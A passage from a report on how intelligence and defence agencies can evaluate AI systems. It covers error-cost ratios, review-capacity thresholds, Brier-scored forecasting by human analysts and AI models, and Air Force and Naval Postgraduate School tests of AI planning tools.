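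and lower is better. On that formula the analyst in the table would score 0.0575 and the system 0.081, so the analyst would win. NIST changes the weights from time to time: Greenberg, Diduch and colleagues (2025), in *The 2024 NIST Speaker Recognition Evaluation*, list updated cost parameters among that round's new features.

The weights also depend on who is expected to use the system. NIST's *2011 TRECVID Multimedia Event Detection Evaluation Plan* (2011) covers software that searches video clips for events such as parades. It sets developers a target miss rate of 12.5 times the false alarm rate, on the grounds that a typical searcher would not tolerate false alarms on the first page of results. At that ratio, a system that missed 25 percent of the parades would raise false alarms on 2 percent of the other clips. An analyst searching the same clips for preparations for an attack might accept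 many pages of false alarms to avoid missing a relevant clip.

### When analysts' time is the limit

For systems that choose what analysts read, Ish and colleagues compare performance without estimating how much harm a miss does. A false positive only takes up review time, so they hold that time constant and count the useful items found.

Ish and colleagues give the example of an analyst who receives 10,000 images a day, of which 10 are useful, and has time to look at 100. In the model, she cannot tell which images are promising without opening them. If she picks at random, she finds an average of 0.1 useful images a day, or one every ten days. The table compares two imaginary systems from their paper with a program that flags nothing.

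| | Recall | Specificity | Accuracy | Images flagged | Useful images found in 100 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System 1 | 62% | 98% | 98% | about 206 | 3 |
| System 2 | 10% | 99% | 99% | about 101 | 1 |
| Flags nothing | 0% | 100% | 99.9% | 0 | 0.1 |

System 1 flags 6.2 of the 10 useful images on an average day, along with about 200 useless ones. The analyst has time to check about half of these 206 images, so she finds about 3 useful ones. System 2 makes half as many false positives but flags only one useful image a day, so she finds at most one. System 2 is still more accurate because 9,990 of the 10,000 images are useless. Halving the false positives adds about 100 correct answers, while missing five more useful images subtracts only about five.

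The program that flags nothing has the highest accuracy because so few images are useful, but an analyst using it still chooses images at random. This program would meet a standard of 99 percent accuracy, while System 1 would not.

An agency can also take the benefit as saved time. The analyst has to look at only 3.3 images a day with System 1, or 10 with System 2, to match her old rate of one useful image every ten days. Or she could look at 50 images a day with System 1, which would take half the time and still yield about 1.5 useful ones.

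The better of two systems can depend on how many images analysts have time to review. Suppose a cautious system flags 100 images, 5 of them useful, and a broader one flags 400, 9 of them useful. An analyst who reviews 100 images finds 5 useful ones with the cautious system and about 2 with the broader one. If she and a colleague review 400 between them, they find about 5 with the cautious system and 9 with the broader one. An agency that tests both systems in a well-staffed trial could therefore buy the wrong one for an understaffed office.

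Review capacity also determines the best threshold. Ish and colleagues show that the system should usually flag exactly as many items as analysts can review. Suppose an analyst can read 100 images and the system flags 200. She reads half of them at random and finds about half of the useful images among them. A higher threshold would remove the lower-scoring half and leave her with more than half of the useful ones. Suppose instead that the system flags only 50. She reads those and then picks 50 more at random from the thousands that remain. A lower threshold would have given her the system's next-best 50. The share of useful images she finds equals the system's recall when the threshold matches her capacity.

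The proof requires that, as the threshold falls, each newly flagged item is less likely to be useful than the ones before it. Ish and colleagues think this condition will rarely be a problem, because engineers can combine classifiers to repair a system that violates it. Software that shows its scores can reach the same result more simply by ranking the images and letting the analyst work down the list until she runs out of time.

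The choice of threshold can greatly affect how many useful items a user finds. Ish and colleagues built a demonstration classifier and simulated a user who could review 40 percent of the items. Depending on the threshold, the user found from 40 percent of the useful items, no better than chance, to nearly all of them. The classifier worked on pairs of questions from Quora, with the base rate set at 15 percent, so the result is weak evidence of how well an intelligence system would perform. It does suggest that an agency should reset the threshold whenever it adds or removes reviewers.

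The model treats every item as either useful or useless, while a real report can be mildly interesting or critical. It doesn't account for the fact that analysts can often tell from a title that a report is worthless, or that some items take much longer to read than others. It also assumes that items arrive in daily batches, so it fits poorly with warning systems, which have to raise an alarm as soon as they detect something. Ish and colleagues acknowledge all of these limits and recommend that agencies adapt the model to each case.

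### Costs that share no unit

The expected-cost rule works best in business. Ish and colleagues describe a company that uses a classifier to decide who sees an advertisement. A false positive costs the price of the advertisement, and a true positive earns the profit on a sale minus that price. Both amounts are in dollars, so the company can add them up.

A missile warning system at a military base is a much harder case. A false alarm interrupts work while people prepare for an attack that never comes, whereas a miss can lead to deaths and the loss of equipment. Ish and colleagues object that these consequences cannot be measured in the same unit. In intelligence work, errors can also delay warnings. A government that learns of an invasion a week late has lost a week in which to negotiate or move troops, and the value of that week depends on what it would have done.

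Defenders of the cost rule can fairly reply that it does not require a price for every outcome. Elkan counts wasted time and the severity of an illness as costs, and Swets and colleagues say that people who cannot put a figure on each outcome can use a ratio instead, such as caring twice as much about being right when severe weather is coming as when it is not. Every threshold implies such a ratio, even if no one states it. In Swets and colleagues' example from breast cancer screening, doctors who refuse to compare anxiety with death must still choose between ordering further tests at a 5 percent probability of cancer and at a 2 percent probability. By the formula above, the first threshold implies that a miss is 19 times as bad as a false positive, and the second that it is 49 times as bad. The lower threshold finds 95 of every 100 cancers instead of 80, but it also sends 50 of every 100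 healthy women for more tests instead of 20.

The reply shows that nobody can avoid the tradeoff, but it does not give an agency a way to find the right ratio. A ratio inferred from an existing threshold may only reflect an engineer's default setting. Often, though, a range is enough. In the comparison of the analyst with the AI system, the break-even ratio was about 30. If senior officials judge one miss to be as bad as anywhere from 100 to 5,000 false positives, they all have reason to prefer the system and need not resolve the rest of their disagreement. If their estimates run from 5 to 200, they fall on both sides of the break-even ratio, and the calculation does not settle the choice. It is best to collect the estimates separately and in advance, since an official who expects blame for only one of the errors may exaggerate how serious it is.

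A more serious difficulty is that the rule adds up the costs of errors as though the twentieth did the same harm as the first. Ish and colleagues doubt that costs in intelligence can be added this way. One false missile alarm in a month disturbs a base's sleep, but after twenty, people may stop going to the shelters, and a correct alarm would no longer protect them. A false warning of nuclear attack could do more harm than any number of disturbed nights. Misses interact too. Overlooking a report about a shipment may do no harm if nine others cover it, but could be a disaster if it is the only one.

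The ratio also changes with the level of the work. Tactical intelligence supports immediate operations, while strategic intelligence informs senior officials about broader questions over longer periods. Ish and colleagues suggest that strategic analysts may be able to tolerate more false positives because they have more time to check a system's output. For example, an analyst studying where an army will be based next year can discard a false sighting of a convoy once better images arrive, but a patrol commander with five minutes to react may send people the wrong way because of it. A miss can also do more harm to the patrol, which may not get a second chance to spot the convoy. Both errors are therefore more harmful in tactical work, and it is hard to say in general which harm increases more. An agency that uses one detector at both levels needs to ask the users at each level separately how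 harmful each error is.

### Capping one error

When officials cannot agree on a ratio, they can set a limit on the worse error and ask engineers to minimise the other. Statisticians call this the Neyman–Pearson approach, after the theory of hypothesis testing in which a researcher fixes the acceptable rate of false positives and then minimises the rate of missed effects. *Non-splitting Neyman-Pearson Classifiers* (2021) dates its use in machine-learning classification to the early 2000s, and *Tightening Control in Neyman–Pearson Linear Classification* (Huang, 2026) traces the underlying statistical idea to 1950. *Imbalanced classification* (2020), a review, treats it as one of three main approaches, alongside minimising total errors and minimising their weighted cost.

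Medicine uses such limits for much the same reason that an intelligence agency might. Huang notes that some harms of screening, such as anxiety and pain, are hard to quantify precisely, so clinicians fix the recall of a test and then seek the highest specificity. Swets and colleagues say this goal is suitable when people can say that an error rate is acceptable up to some level and intolerable above it. A commander may well be able to set a limit of one missed launcher in twenty without being able to say how many analyst hours finding a launcher is worth.

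*Instance-Based Classification through Hypothesis Testing* (2019) identifies the main advantage of its approach as letting the user hold the chosen error below the limit with high probability. Huang observes that no learned classifier that converges on the best possible one can guarantee the limit on a finite sample. In his simulations, classifiers tuned to exactly 95 percent recall on their training data averaged less than that on new data, because fitting selects the combination of measurements that seems to work best, and its apparent performance is partly due to chance.

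Huang shows that for linear classifiers, which add up weighted measurements and compare the total with a threshold, this average shortfall shrinks in proportion to n^(−2/3), where n is the sample size, so eight times as much data cuts it to a quarter. To correct for it, he repeatedly splits the data in half, measures the difference between the threshold fitted on one half and the threshold needed on the other, and scales that difference to the full sample. He applies the method to cancer detection, and the exact formula may not carry over to the large neural networks that analyze satellite images. But the reason for the shortfall is general enough that an agency should never accept a recall figure calculated from the same data used to set the threshold.

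A standard must also specify how confident the agency wants to be that a system meets the limit. Huang distinguishes between meeting the limit on average and meeting it with a specified high probability. A system that finds 95 of 100 launchers in a fresh test could easily have a true recall below 95 percent. To show with 95 percent confidence that its recall is at least 95 percent, the system would have to find 59 out of 59 launchers, because a system with exactly 95 percent recall would do that only about 5 percent of the time (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048). Allowing one miss raises the number of launchers needed to 93. At a base rate of 1 percent, those tests require about 5,900 and 9,300 images.

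Limiting one type of error can greatly increase the other. If the rates from the breast cancer example applied to 10,000 images that include 100 launchers, raising recall from 80 to 95 percent would find 15 more launchers and add 2,970 false positives, or 198 for each extra launcher. A commander who requires 95 percent recall is in effect judging that finding an extra launcher is worth that many false positives, and should see the figure before signing the standard. A fixed minimum of 95 percent also rejects a system with 94.9 percent recall, even if that system would save thousands of hours.

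A standard should limit the error that does more harm. For missile warning, it would normally limit misses. For target nomination, it would limit false positives, since nobody can undo a strike. A target nomination standard should limit the share of nominations that are wrong as well as the false positive rate, because when real targets are rare, even a very low false positive rate can produce a list that is mostly wrong.

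### Reporting the misses that remain

Officials can also wait to set the required performance level until they have seen how much effort each level would take. Ish and colleagues propose this for systems that direct analysts' attention. The evaluator reports how many useful items analysts would still miss for each amount of review effort, and a manager decides how much effort to allocate.

With their demonstration classifier, a user who reviewed 20 percent of the items found about 90 percent of the useful ones, and finding nearly all of them took twice as many reviews. At those rates, if 1,500 of 10,000 items were useful, reviewing 2,000 would leave about 150 useful items unread, and reviewing 4,000 would leave almost none. The manager can then ask whether those 150 items are worth another 2,000 reviews, or about 13 reviews each. She still has to judge how much a miss matters, but this is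 far easier than judging it in the abstract, particularly if she can look at a sample of the items that would go unread.

In its video tests, NIST similarly reports results at each developer's chosen threshold, but it also plots miss rates against false alarm rates across all thresholds, so readers with different priorities can pick another. An agency could ask every vendor for such a curve and choose the threshold itself. It could then change the threshold later without commissioning a new test.

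The method works because a false positive in this kind of system only wastes time. False positives in collection support also mostly waste time, though a manager would have to count any risk to the aircraft as well. For target nomination, a table comparing misses with review hours would leave out the people harmed by wrong strikes. The evaluator would have to report both missed targets and wrong nominations that pass review, and the agency would still need a firm limit on those wrong nominations.

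## How accurate human analysts are when their judgements are scored

An agency that wants software to match its analysts needs to know how accurate the analysts are, and few agencies do. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, write that most intelligence organisations do not track how their forecasts turn out. Friedman and Zeckhauser, in *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable*, say the same of the US intelligence community. Without scores, nobody can check whether the community's critics are generalising from a handful of failures. The best public evidence comes from a Canadian office that gave numerical probabilities in its forecasts and from forecasting contests funded by the US intelligence community.

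### The Brier score

The usual measure of a probability forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. If an analyst gives an 80 percent chance that a ceasefire will last until June, and it does, that forecast scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. If she also gives a 30 percent chance of a coup, and no coup happens, that forecast scores (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09, and her average is 0.065. Lower scores are better. Perfect foresight scores 0, and always answering "50 percent" scores 0.25.

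An analyst can expect the best score when she reports the probability she believes. If she believes the ceasefire has an 80 percent chance and says so, she can expect an average score of 0.16 on forecasts like it. If she rounds up to 100 percent to sound decisive, she can expect a worse average of 0.20, because the one forecast in five that fails adds a full point.

Some researchers calculate the Brier score by adding the squared errors for both "yes" and "no", which doubles every score. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015) uses this version, so a 75 percent forecast of something that happens scores 0.125 instead of 0.0625. A buyer comparing a vendor's Brier score with a published score for human analysts should check that both use the same scale.

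A Brier score combines calibration with discrimination, which is how well a forecaster separates events that happen from events that do not. If 50 of 100 possible events occur, a forecaster who answers "50 percent" every time is perfectly calibrated but gives no help in telling which events will occur. Another forecaster, who says 60 percent for every event that occurs and 40 percent for every one that does not, is badly calibrated but discriminates perfectly, and a manager who noticed the pattern could correct her numbers. Poor discrimination is much harder to correct, because adjusting the numbers cannot supply knowledge that the forecaster lacks.

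### The Canadian forecasts

Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, studied the work of 15 analysts who covered the Middle East and Africa for the Canadian government's strategic intelligence unit from March 2005 to December 2011. In internal versions of their reports, the analysts gave each forecast a probability on a nine-step scale. For example, they gave a 1 in 10 chance that either of two countries would launch an offensive war within six months. Two outside experts later judged what had happened, and they agreed on 90 percent of the 50 forecasts they both judged.

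Of the 1,514 forecasts in the main analysis, 94 percent were on the right side of 50 percent. The average Brier score was 0.074, which Mandel and Barnes break down as

Brier score = outcome variance − discrimination + calibration error

0.074 = 0.240 − 0.182 + 0.016

Someone who answered every question with the overall base rate would have scored 0.240, the outcome variance. The analysts' discrimination reduced that score by about three-quarters. Calibration error added a little back, mostly because the analysts were too cautious. The best-fitting correction changed a 75 percent forecast to about 92 percent and cut the typical gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies from 12.7 percentage points to 4.2. Mandel and Barnes fitted and tested the correction on the same forecasts, so it would probably help less with new ones. They advise other agencies not to copy it without studying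 their own forecasts.

Senior analysts discriminated better than junior ones, though both groups did well. The scores reflect the work of an office more than of individuals, because managers reviewed each forecast and the analysts usually consulted other experts and officials while drafting. If software replaced only the analyst's first draft, its forecasts would have to match this record after the same review.

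The record also covers only 39 percent of the 3,881 judgements Mandel and Barnes started with. They excluded 1,566 that were explanations or forecasts conditional on some other event, 372 that used words such as "could" or "might" that were too imprecise to turn into a number, 381 with unclear outcomes, and 48 others. Excluding the vague and unclear forecasts does not seem to have produced the good result. Scoring the vague forecasts as 50 percent raised the average score only to 0.097, and giving the unclear outcomes partial credit raised it to 0.090.

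*Judging political judgment* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2014) raises a more serious objection, that the questions may have been easy. More than half of the forecasts scored 0 or 0.01, meaning that the analysts were nearly certain and right. About 96 percent of all the forecasts looked less than a year ahead. Experts rated the questions' difficulty only afterwards, when an event that never happened can seem to have been unlikely all along. Tetlock and Mellers draw a comparison with weather forecasting, which is easier in Phoenix, where the weather seldom changes, than in St. Louis. Tetlock's earlier study of political experts found far worse results, but many of those forecasts looked five or more years ahead, and the experts were anonymous and did not have to defend their forecasts to a manager.

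Mandel and Barnes tested the objection in a larger follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (2017). If easy questions explained the analysts' success, their near-certain forecasts should have discriminated best, but those discriminated less well than the others. The analysts were also as accurate on their key judgements as on the rest. This weakens the objection but doesn't rule it out, because nobody else forecast the same events. A simple rule such as "expect no change" might also have beaten 0.240 by a wide margin. An agency that scores its analysts should score such a rule alongside them.

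### The US tournaments

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, avoided the problem of unequal questions by giving everyone the same ones. From 2011 to 2015 it ran a contest among five university-based teams, which recruited volunteers to forecast world events. *Forecasting tournaments* (2014) describes how the intelligence community chose more than 200 questions, on subjects from oil prices to clashes between China and Japan. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* covers two years of results, with more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 people on 199 events.

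Tetlock and Mellers's team, the Good Judgment Project, won the tournament. Its best methods for combining forecasts were on the right side of 50 percent in 86.2 percent of daily forecasts. This figure is not directly comparable with the Canadian analysts' 94 percent, because the questions were different and the tournament scored forecasts repeatedly over the life of a question. Tetlock and Mellers report that their best teams achieved Brier scores similar to the Canadian analysts' over similar horizons. The project called its top 2 percent of forecasters each year "superforecasters" and put them in teams together.

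A study by Seth Goldstein, an IARPA programme manager, and his colleagues compared the project's forecasts with those of the Intelligence Community Prediction Market, a classified site where US analysts traded on the likelihood of events. Over 139 questions, the project's best method was 34.7 percent more accurate. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, of the forecasting company Good Judgment, identify this study as the best evidence for the often repeated claim that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts with access to secrets by 30 percent. The 30 percent figure comes from an earlier column, by David Ignatius in the *Washington Post* in 2013, and its basis is unclear.

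The winning method drew on ordinary volunteers as well as superforecasters, so the result was not a direct comparison of superforecasters with analysts. The method gave more weight to people with better records, then pushed the combined probability towards 0 or 100 percent. In *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022), the research consultancy Arb points out that the volunteers' own prediction market did about as well as the analysts' market, and that a plain average of the volunteers' forecasts did notably worse. Much of the advantage therefore seems to have come from how the project combined its forecasts, and an agency could combine its analysts' forecasts in the same way. The analysts may also have been forecasting outside their own fields. A commenter on Arb's review noted, for example, that a specialist on the Horn of Africa might have been betting on the value of the rouble.

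Analysts also don't normally work through prediction markets. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, tried to compare the same market with ordinary intelligence reports, using 99 forecasts from 41 reports. The reports expressed probabilities in words rather than numbers, so Stastny and Lehner asked five experienced analysts to estimate the probabilities the reports implied. The market was more accurate than the reports.

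Mandel (2019) reanalysed their data in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate* and found a problem. The five readers had also given their own forecasts before reading each report.

| Forecast | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| Prediction market | 0.188 |
| Readers' own forecasts before seeing the report | 0.194 |
| Readers' estimates of what the report implied | 0.252 |
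| Readers' own forecasts at the end | 0.150 |

The five readers, working alone, were about as accurate as the market. They did worse only when they had to turn the reports' wording into numbers. Those numbers tended to follow the readers' own opinions, so the reports' score partly reflects those opinions. The readers' final forecasts were the most accurate, but their lead over the market was not statistically significant, and they had newer information by then.

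The claim that trained amateurs beat professional analysts is unproven. It is also unclear whether subject expertise helps. The Forecasting Research Institute, a US research group, found in its *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* that superforecasters and domain experts performed about equally on 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025.

### Grading the reasoning instead

Agencies more often grade how an analyst reached a judgement than whether it came true. *How do we know if an intelligence analytic product is good?* (Riehle, 2025) describes the US system, which grades reports against official standards of analytic tradecraft, such as describing sources properly and considering alternatives. In the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, two graders separately score a report from 0 to 3 on each standard, then discuss their scores until they agree, and a third person reviews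 the result. Accuracy is one of the standards, but the office normally does not grade it because it is so hard to determine.

Graders do not always see the same qualities in a report. Riehle cites research by Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman which found that scores on these standards can vary widely and that graders need training to apply them consistently. The US office trains its graders, though Riehle doubts that training can fully overcome their different backgrounds. A consensus score also hides disagreement. If one grader gives a 1, the other gives a 3, and they settle on 2, the file looks the same as if both had given a 2.

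An agency that wants AI to grade reports should therefore keep the separate scores and work out how often graders would agree by chance. Suppose two graders each give 70 percent of reports a 2, 15 percent a 1 and 15 percent a 3. They would agree on about 54 percent of reports even if neither had read them. A program that agreed with a human grader 60 percent of the time would be only slightly better than chance.

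One good argument for grading analysts on their process is that outcomes depend partly on luck. If a perfectly calibrated analyst gives 90 percent to each of ten independent events, there is a 65 percent chance that at least one won't happen. Punishing her for that failure would teach her nothing useful. Managers can also grade reasoning as soon as a report is finished, even for explanations, which may never have a checkable outcome.

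Good grades may not lead to good forecasts. Riehle reports that in 2010 a senior official at the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service, described steady improvement against the standards, and asks whether the better grades made the reports any more successful. Other critics he cites fear that tired graders will apply the standards mechanically, or that the standards will discourage creative thinking. These problems matter more for AI, because a language model can easily produce a paragraph on alternative explanations whether or not it has evaluated them. Tetlock and Mellers add that an agency that doesn't score its judgements tends to learn only to avoid its last mistake. It warns more often after missing an attack and less often after a false alarm, without getting any better at telling real threats from false ones.

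Accuracy over hundreds of forecasts is better evidence than the quality of reasoning for approving a system or a method. But when a minister must read a single report tomorrow, reviewers can check only its reasoning.

### Forecasts that resist scoring

In Mandel and Barnes's follow-up, 1,609 of 3,622 intelligence forecasts were too imprecise to score. Tetlock, in Harvard Kennedy School's *How should policymakers use forecasting*, says that "a distinct possibility" can mean anything from 20 to 80 percent. If the event happens, reading the phrase as 20 percent gives a Brier score of 0.64, and reading it as 80 percent gives 0.04. He also thinks prominent experts have little reason to be clearer, because they can lose status if they give a number and turn out to be wrong.

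Riehle describes a 1951 review of 36 assessments by Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, which found 25 correct, 3 incorrect and 8 not yet proved wrong. The reviewers admitted that the committee had sometimes worded its assessments so equivocally that they left a wide margin of error. The committee had also failed to foresee the Berlin blockade of 1948 and North Korea's invasion of the South in 1950. Neither failure is among the three errors, because the review covered only written forecasts. Such a review can find false positives, but it misses the worst false negatives, where nobody wrote a warning at all. The CIA attempted similar reviews from 1955 but never arrived at an overall success rate.

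A forecast can also change the event. Suppose an analyst gives a 90 percent chance of invasion, her government mobilises, and the enemy does not invade. Her Brier score is 0.81, while a colleague who said 10 percent gets a better score of 0.01. She may still have been right about what would have happened without the mobilisation. Riehle quotes an Estonian general who, for this reason, told his intelligence chief that "failure is written into your job description". The analyst could instead have forecast what would happen if the government did nothing, but that forecast could not be scored once the government mobilised.

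Even on clear questions, the Brier score penalizes a missed war and a false alarm equally. A forecast of 10 percent for a war that happens and a forecast of 90 percent for a war that does not both score 0.81. Tetlock and Mellers note that an analyst whose only error was missing World War III should not expect praise. A warning standard therefore needs separate figures for misses and false alarms, even when the average score is good.

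### AI forecasters against expert humans

AI systems have recently begun to forecast about as well as the best people on public questions that resolve within months. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of contests run by the forecasting platform Metaculus and of related research, reports that in October 2025 the language model GPT-4.5 scored 0.101 on the ForecastBench test, where lower scores are better, and superforecasters scored 0.081.

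Metaculus also compares a team of its professional forecasters with a team of the best AI programs, or bots, on questions whose answers nobody yet knows. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bots' average score per question relative to the professionals, where zero means a tie.

| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 |
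| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer difference is far too small to show that the professionals were better, although four of the ten each beat every bot. The choice of bots for the team mattered a great deal, since a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

Bots have also beaten people in open competition. AI systems took first, second and fifth place against hundreds of entrants in the summer Metaculus Cup, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). The questions included the price of Brent crude and the spread of a hantavirus outbreak. Some of the bots' work closely resembles an intelligence analyst's. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen describes its system reading Ethiopian election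 results in Amharic.

ForecastBench compares AI directly with superforecasters. Half of its questions are generated from data series, such as records of armed conflict, and half come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system, which combines several models and searches for current news, ranked above the superforecasters on the market questions.

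In *Not So Fast* (2026), Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the comparison. The human forecasts date from July 2024, so the institute has to estimate how the same people would have done on later questions, and it acknowledges that this estimate becomes less reliable with time. The forecasters also worked largely alone and seldom updated their forecasts, although superforecasters normally discuss and update theirs. The Metaculus results don't depend on such an estimate, because the professionals there answer the same new questions as the bots, and those results also point to a near-tie.

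Another objection is that a system can score well on the market questions by repeating a good forecast that someone else has made. ForecastBench gives AI systems the current market price, and Good Judgment notes that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) found that none of the benchmark's 527 forecasters had reliably beaten the price, although Cassi's system and the superforecasters came close. An intelligence agency would face the same problem if it gave a system the agency's own assessments and then scored the system's conclusions, so it should also score the assessments alone.

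If an agency tests an AI system on old questions from its archive, the model may have read about the outcomes in training. Telling it to ignore them is not enough. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites an experiment in which models told to pretend they did not know the outcomes still scored very differently from models that really did not know. Hindsight affects human graders too, but they can score forecasts that analysts wrote down beforehand. The safest way to test an AI system is on events that have not happened yet.

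### Judgements without a baseline

These results do not establish whether AI can match intelligence analysts. The best tournament teams scored about as well as the Canadian analysts, and AI now scores about as well as superforecasters, but each comparison used different questions, and none of the public contests tested AI systems on classified reports. Secret sources might give analysts an advantage that the contests do not measure, or analysts might trust those sources too much.

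Several kinds of judgement have almost no human scores for AI to match. Mandel and Barnes did not score explanations (such as why a government fell) or conditional forecasts (such as what a militia would do if its leader died), which together made up 40 percent of the judgements in their sample. Policymakers often need conditional forecasts most, because they are choosing between actions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional forecasts than on ordinary questions about a year before it was published, and that researchers are still building a better test. Questions about causes are even harder to score.

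Long-range forecasts are nearly as poorly measured. The Metaculus Cup lasts four months, and the Canadian forecasts seldom extended beyond a year. A defence ministry deciding which ships to build needs to look decades ahead, and a good record over four months is weak evidence that an analyst or a program can forecast that far ahead.

For the ordinary forecasts in between, an agency could measure its own baseline fairly cheaply. Mandel proposes giving the same questions to analysts using their usual methods and to whatever alternative the agency is considering, with some analysts answering in words and others in numbers. If the alternative is an AI system, it and the analysts should get the same classified material and the same deadline. The agency should choose questions its customers ask and have someone rate their difficulty before the answers are known.

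## Tests of AI systems on analytic and planning tasks

Unlike forecasts, most work by analysts and military staffs cannot be checked against later events. If a commander rejects a battle plan, for example, nobody learns how it would have gone. Researchers who test AI on this work therefore have to write scoring rules, run simulations, or ask experts to mark the answers. Since 2025, AI has done very well in some of these tests and very badly in others.

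### The Air Force planning experiments

The best-known tests are a US Air Force series called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. In each two-week event, software teams build tools for one part of battle management, which is the work of assigning aircraft, weapons and sensors during a fight. Military crews try the tools on simulated problems. The first event took place in April 2025. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Air Force DASH Sprint Pioneers Human-Machine Teaming for Faster Battle Management Decisions* (2025) quotes an officer who said the tools made decisions faster and better, but it gives no scores.

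The second event, in the summer of 2025, covered choosing weapons for a set of targets. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), Robert Claude, a major general on the programme's team, said that human staff wrote three plans in about 16 minutes and the AI tools wrote ten in about eight seconds, which is about 400 times as fast per plan. But some of the AI tools' plans would not have worked, and the errors were subtle, such as overlooking which sensor suits the weather.

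The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) gives a more favourable account, describing the software's accuracy as "on par with human performance". It also says that one change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 percent to more than 90 percent. Both accounts can be true if the human plans also had many flaws. Either way, the speed figures leave out the time needed to find the bad plans. If an officer needs two minutes to check each plan, checking ten takes 20 minutes, which is longer than the staff took to write three.

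AI had its best result in the third event, in September 2025. Seven teams brought tools, and crews from the United States, Canada and Britain drafted plans for problems ranging from an airstrike to protecting a drifting Navy ship. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that people took about 19 minutes and that 48 percent of their plans were viable and tactically valid. The tools took less than a minute, and the best of them reached 97 percent.

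The 48 percent is a weak human baseline. Colonel John Ohlund, who leads the programme, told Breaking Defense (*Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*, 2026) that the organisers deliberately took the crews outside their normal training, gave them an hour for problems that spanned air, sea, space and cyberspace, and kept them under stress. Most crew members knew only air operations. The crews also worked with unclassified stand-ins for their usual networks and data. Experienced joint planners might have done much better. But the problems were new to the software too, both sides received the same 20 or so pages of briefing, and a real war would also give crews problems they had not trained for.

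The 97 percent figure also warrants caution. The company behind the best tool had cleaned up the spreadsheets and rewritten the narrative parts of the briefing so that its software could read them. A unit in the field would need someone to repeat that work whenever the briefing changed. The simulation also could not fully include weather, so organisers introduced it by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. The general cited weather as an example of what the tools had got wrong in the previous event, so the third event provides little evidence that developers had fixed the problem.

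It is also the score of the best tool, and the published accounts leave out the other tools' scores. The highest of several scores is likely to be partly due to luck. If seven tools each produce valid plans 90 percent of the time, and judges score 30 plans from each, there is about a 76 percent chance that at least one tool will get 29 or more right, a score of 97 percent. Luck of this kind could not plausibly explain a 49-point lead over the crews, but it could easily put a tool above a required level of 95 percent. An agency should retest the winner on new problems before approving it.

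Later events were more ambitious but produced less evidence on accuracy. In May 2026 the Air Force connected tools from different companies: one recommended actions against a target, another matched weapons to the actions, and a third built the full plan. Henley, in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, quotes a captain whose team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking and a week later completed five or six with the software. A week of practice may explain some of that gain. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) quotes Ohlund as saying that data analysis was continuing and that early trends showed faster decisions. Accuracy matters more when tools are chained, because errors accumulate. If each of three tools is right 90 percent of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right about 73 percent of the time.

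Another event in July 2026 compared crews' runs with and without the software. Henley's account, *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, again includes no accuracy figures.

### A missile programme with a known outcome

AI did much worse on a test of planning a weapons purchase. *Artificial Intelligence for Unbiased Acquisition Planning* (Last, 2026), a study from the US Naval Postgraduate School, gave eight language models a case that 31 acquisition professionals had worked on in an earlier survey. The task was acquisition planning rather than intelligence analysis, but it involved a problem that analysts often face, which is how much weight to give one dissenting source when everything else in the file points the other way.

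The case was the Joint Common Missile, a real programme. Its managers proposed a 48-month development schedule and a cost of $108,000 to $120,000 per missile. An independent cost office estimated 72 to 144 months and $153,000. Participants had to choose a schedule, a cost and a set of features, and decide whether to develop everything in one step or in two or three increments. The armed services approved single-step development, then cancelled the programme. A later missile succeeded with an incremental plan.

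Last ran each of eight models 30 times: Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, ChatGPT Instant 5.3 and Thinking 5.4, two versions of Gemini, and two smaller open models, Mistral Small 3 and Qwen 2.5. All are now behind the leading systems. The eight models chose the single step in 231 of 240 runs, or 96 percent, compared with 23 percent of the people. Seven of them chose it every time, always with the managers' short schedule and low cost. Only Sonnet sometimes chose two increments, and it usually preferred the independent estimates.

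Last then scored the answers from 1 to 3 on five criteria.

| Criterion | People | Seven models | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conforming to official requirements | 2.4 | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| Analytical rigour | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.3 |
| Internal consistency | 2.1 | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| Use of risk data | 1.8 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Avoiding signs of bias | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.3 |
| Total out of 15 | 10.3 | 7.3 | 11.5 |

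The seven models got full marks for meeting the requirements because they kept every feature the services had asked for, but the independent estimate gave reason to doubt that choice. The models would have ranked above the people under a standard that measured only compliance.

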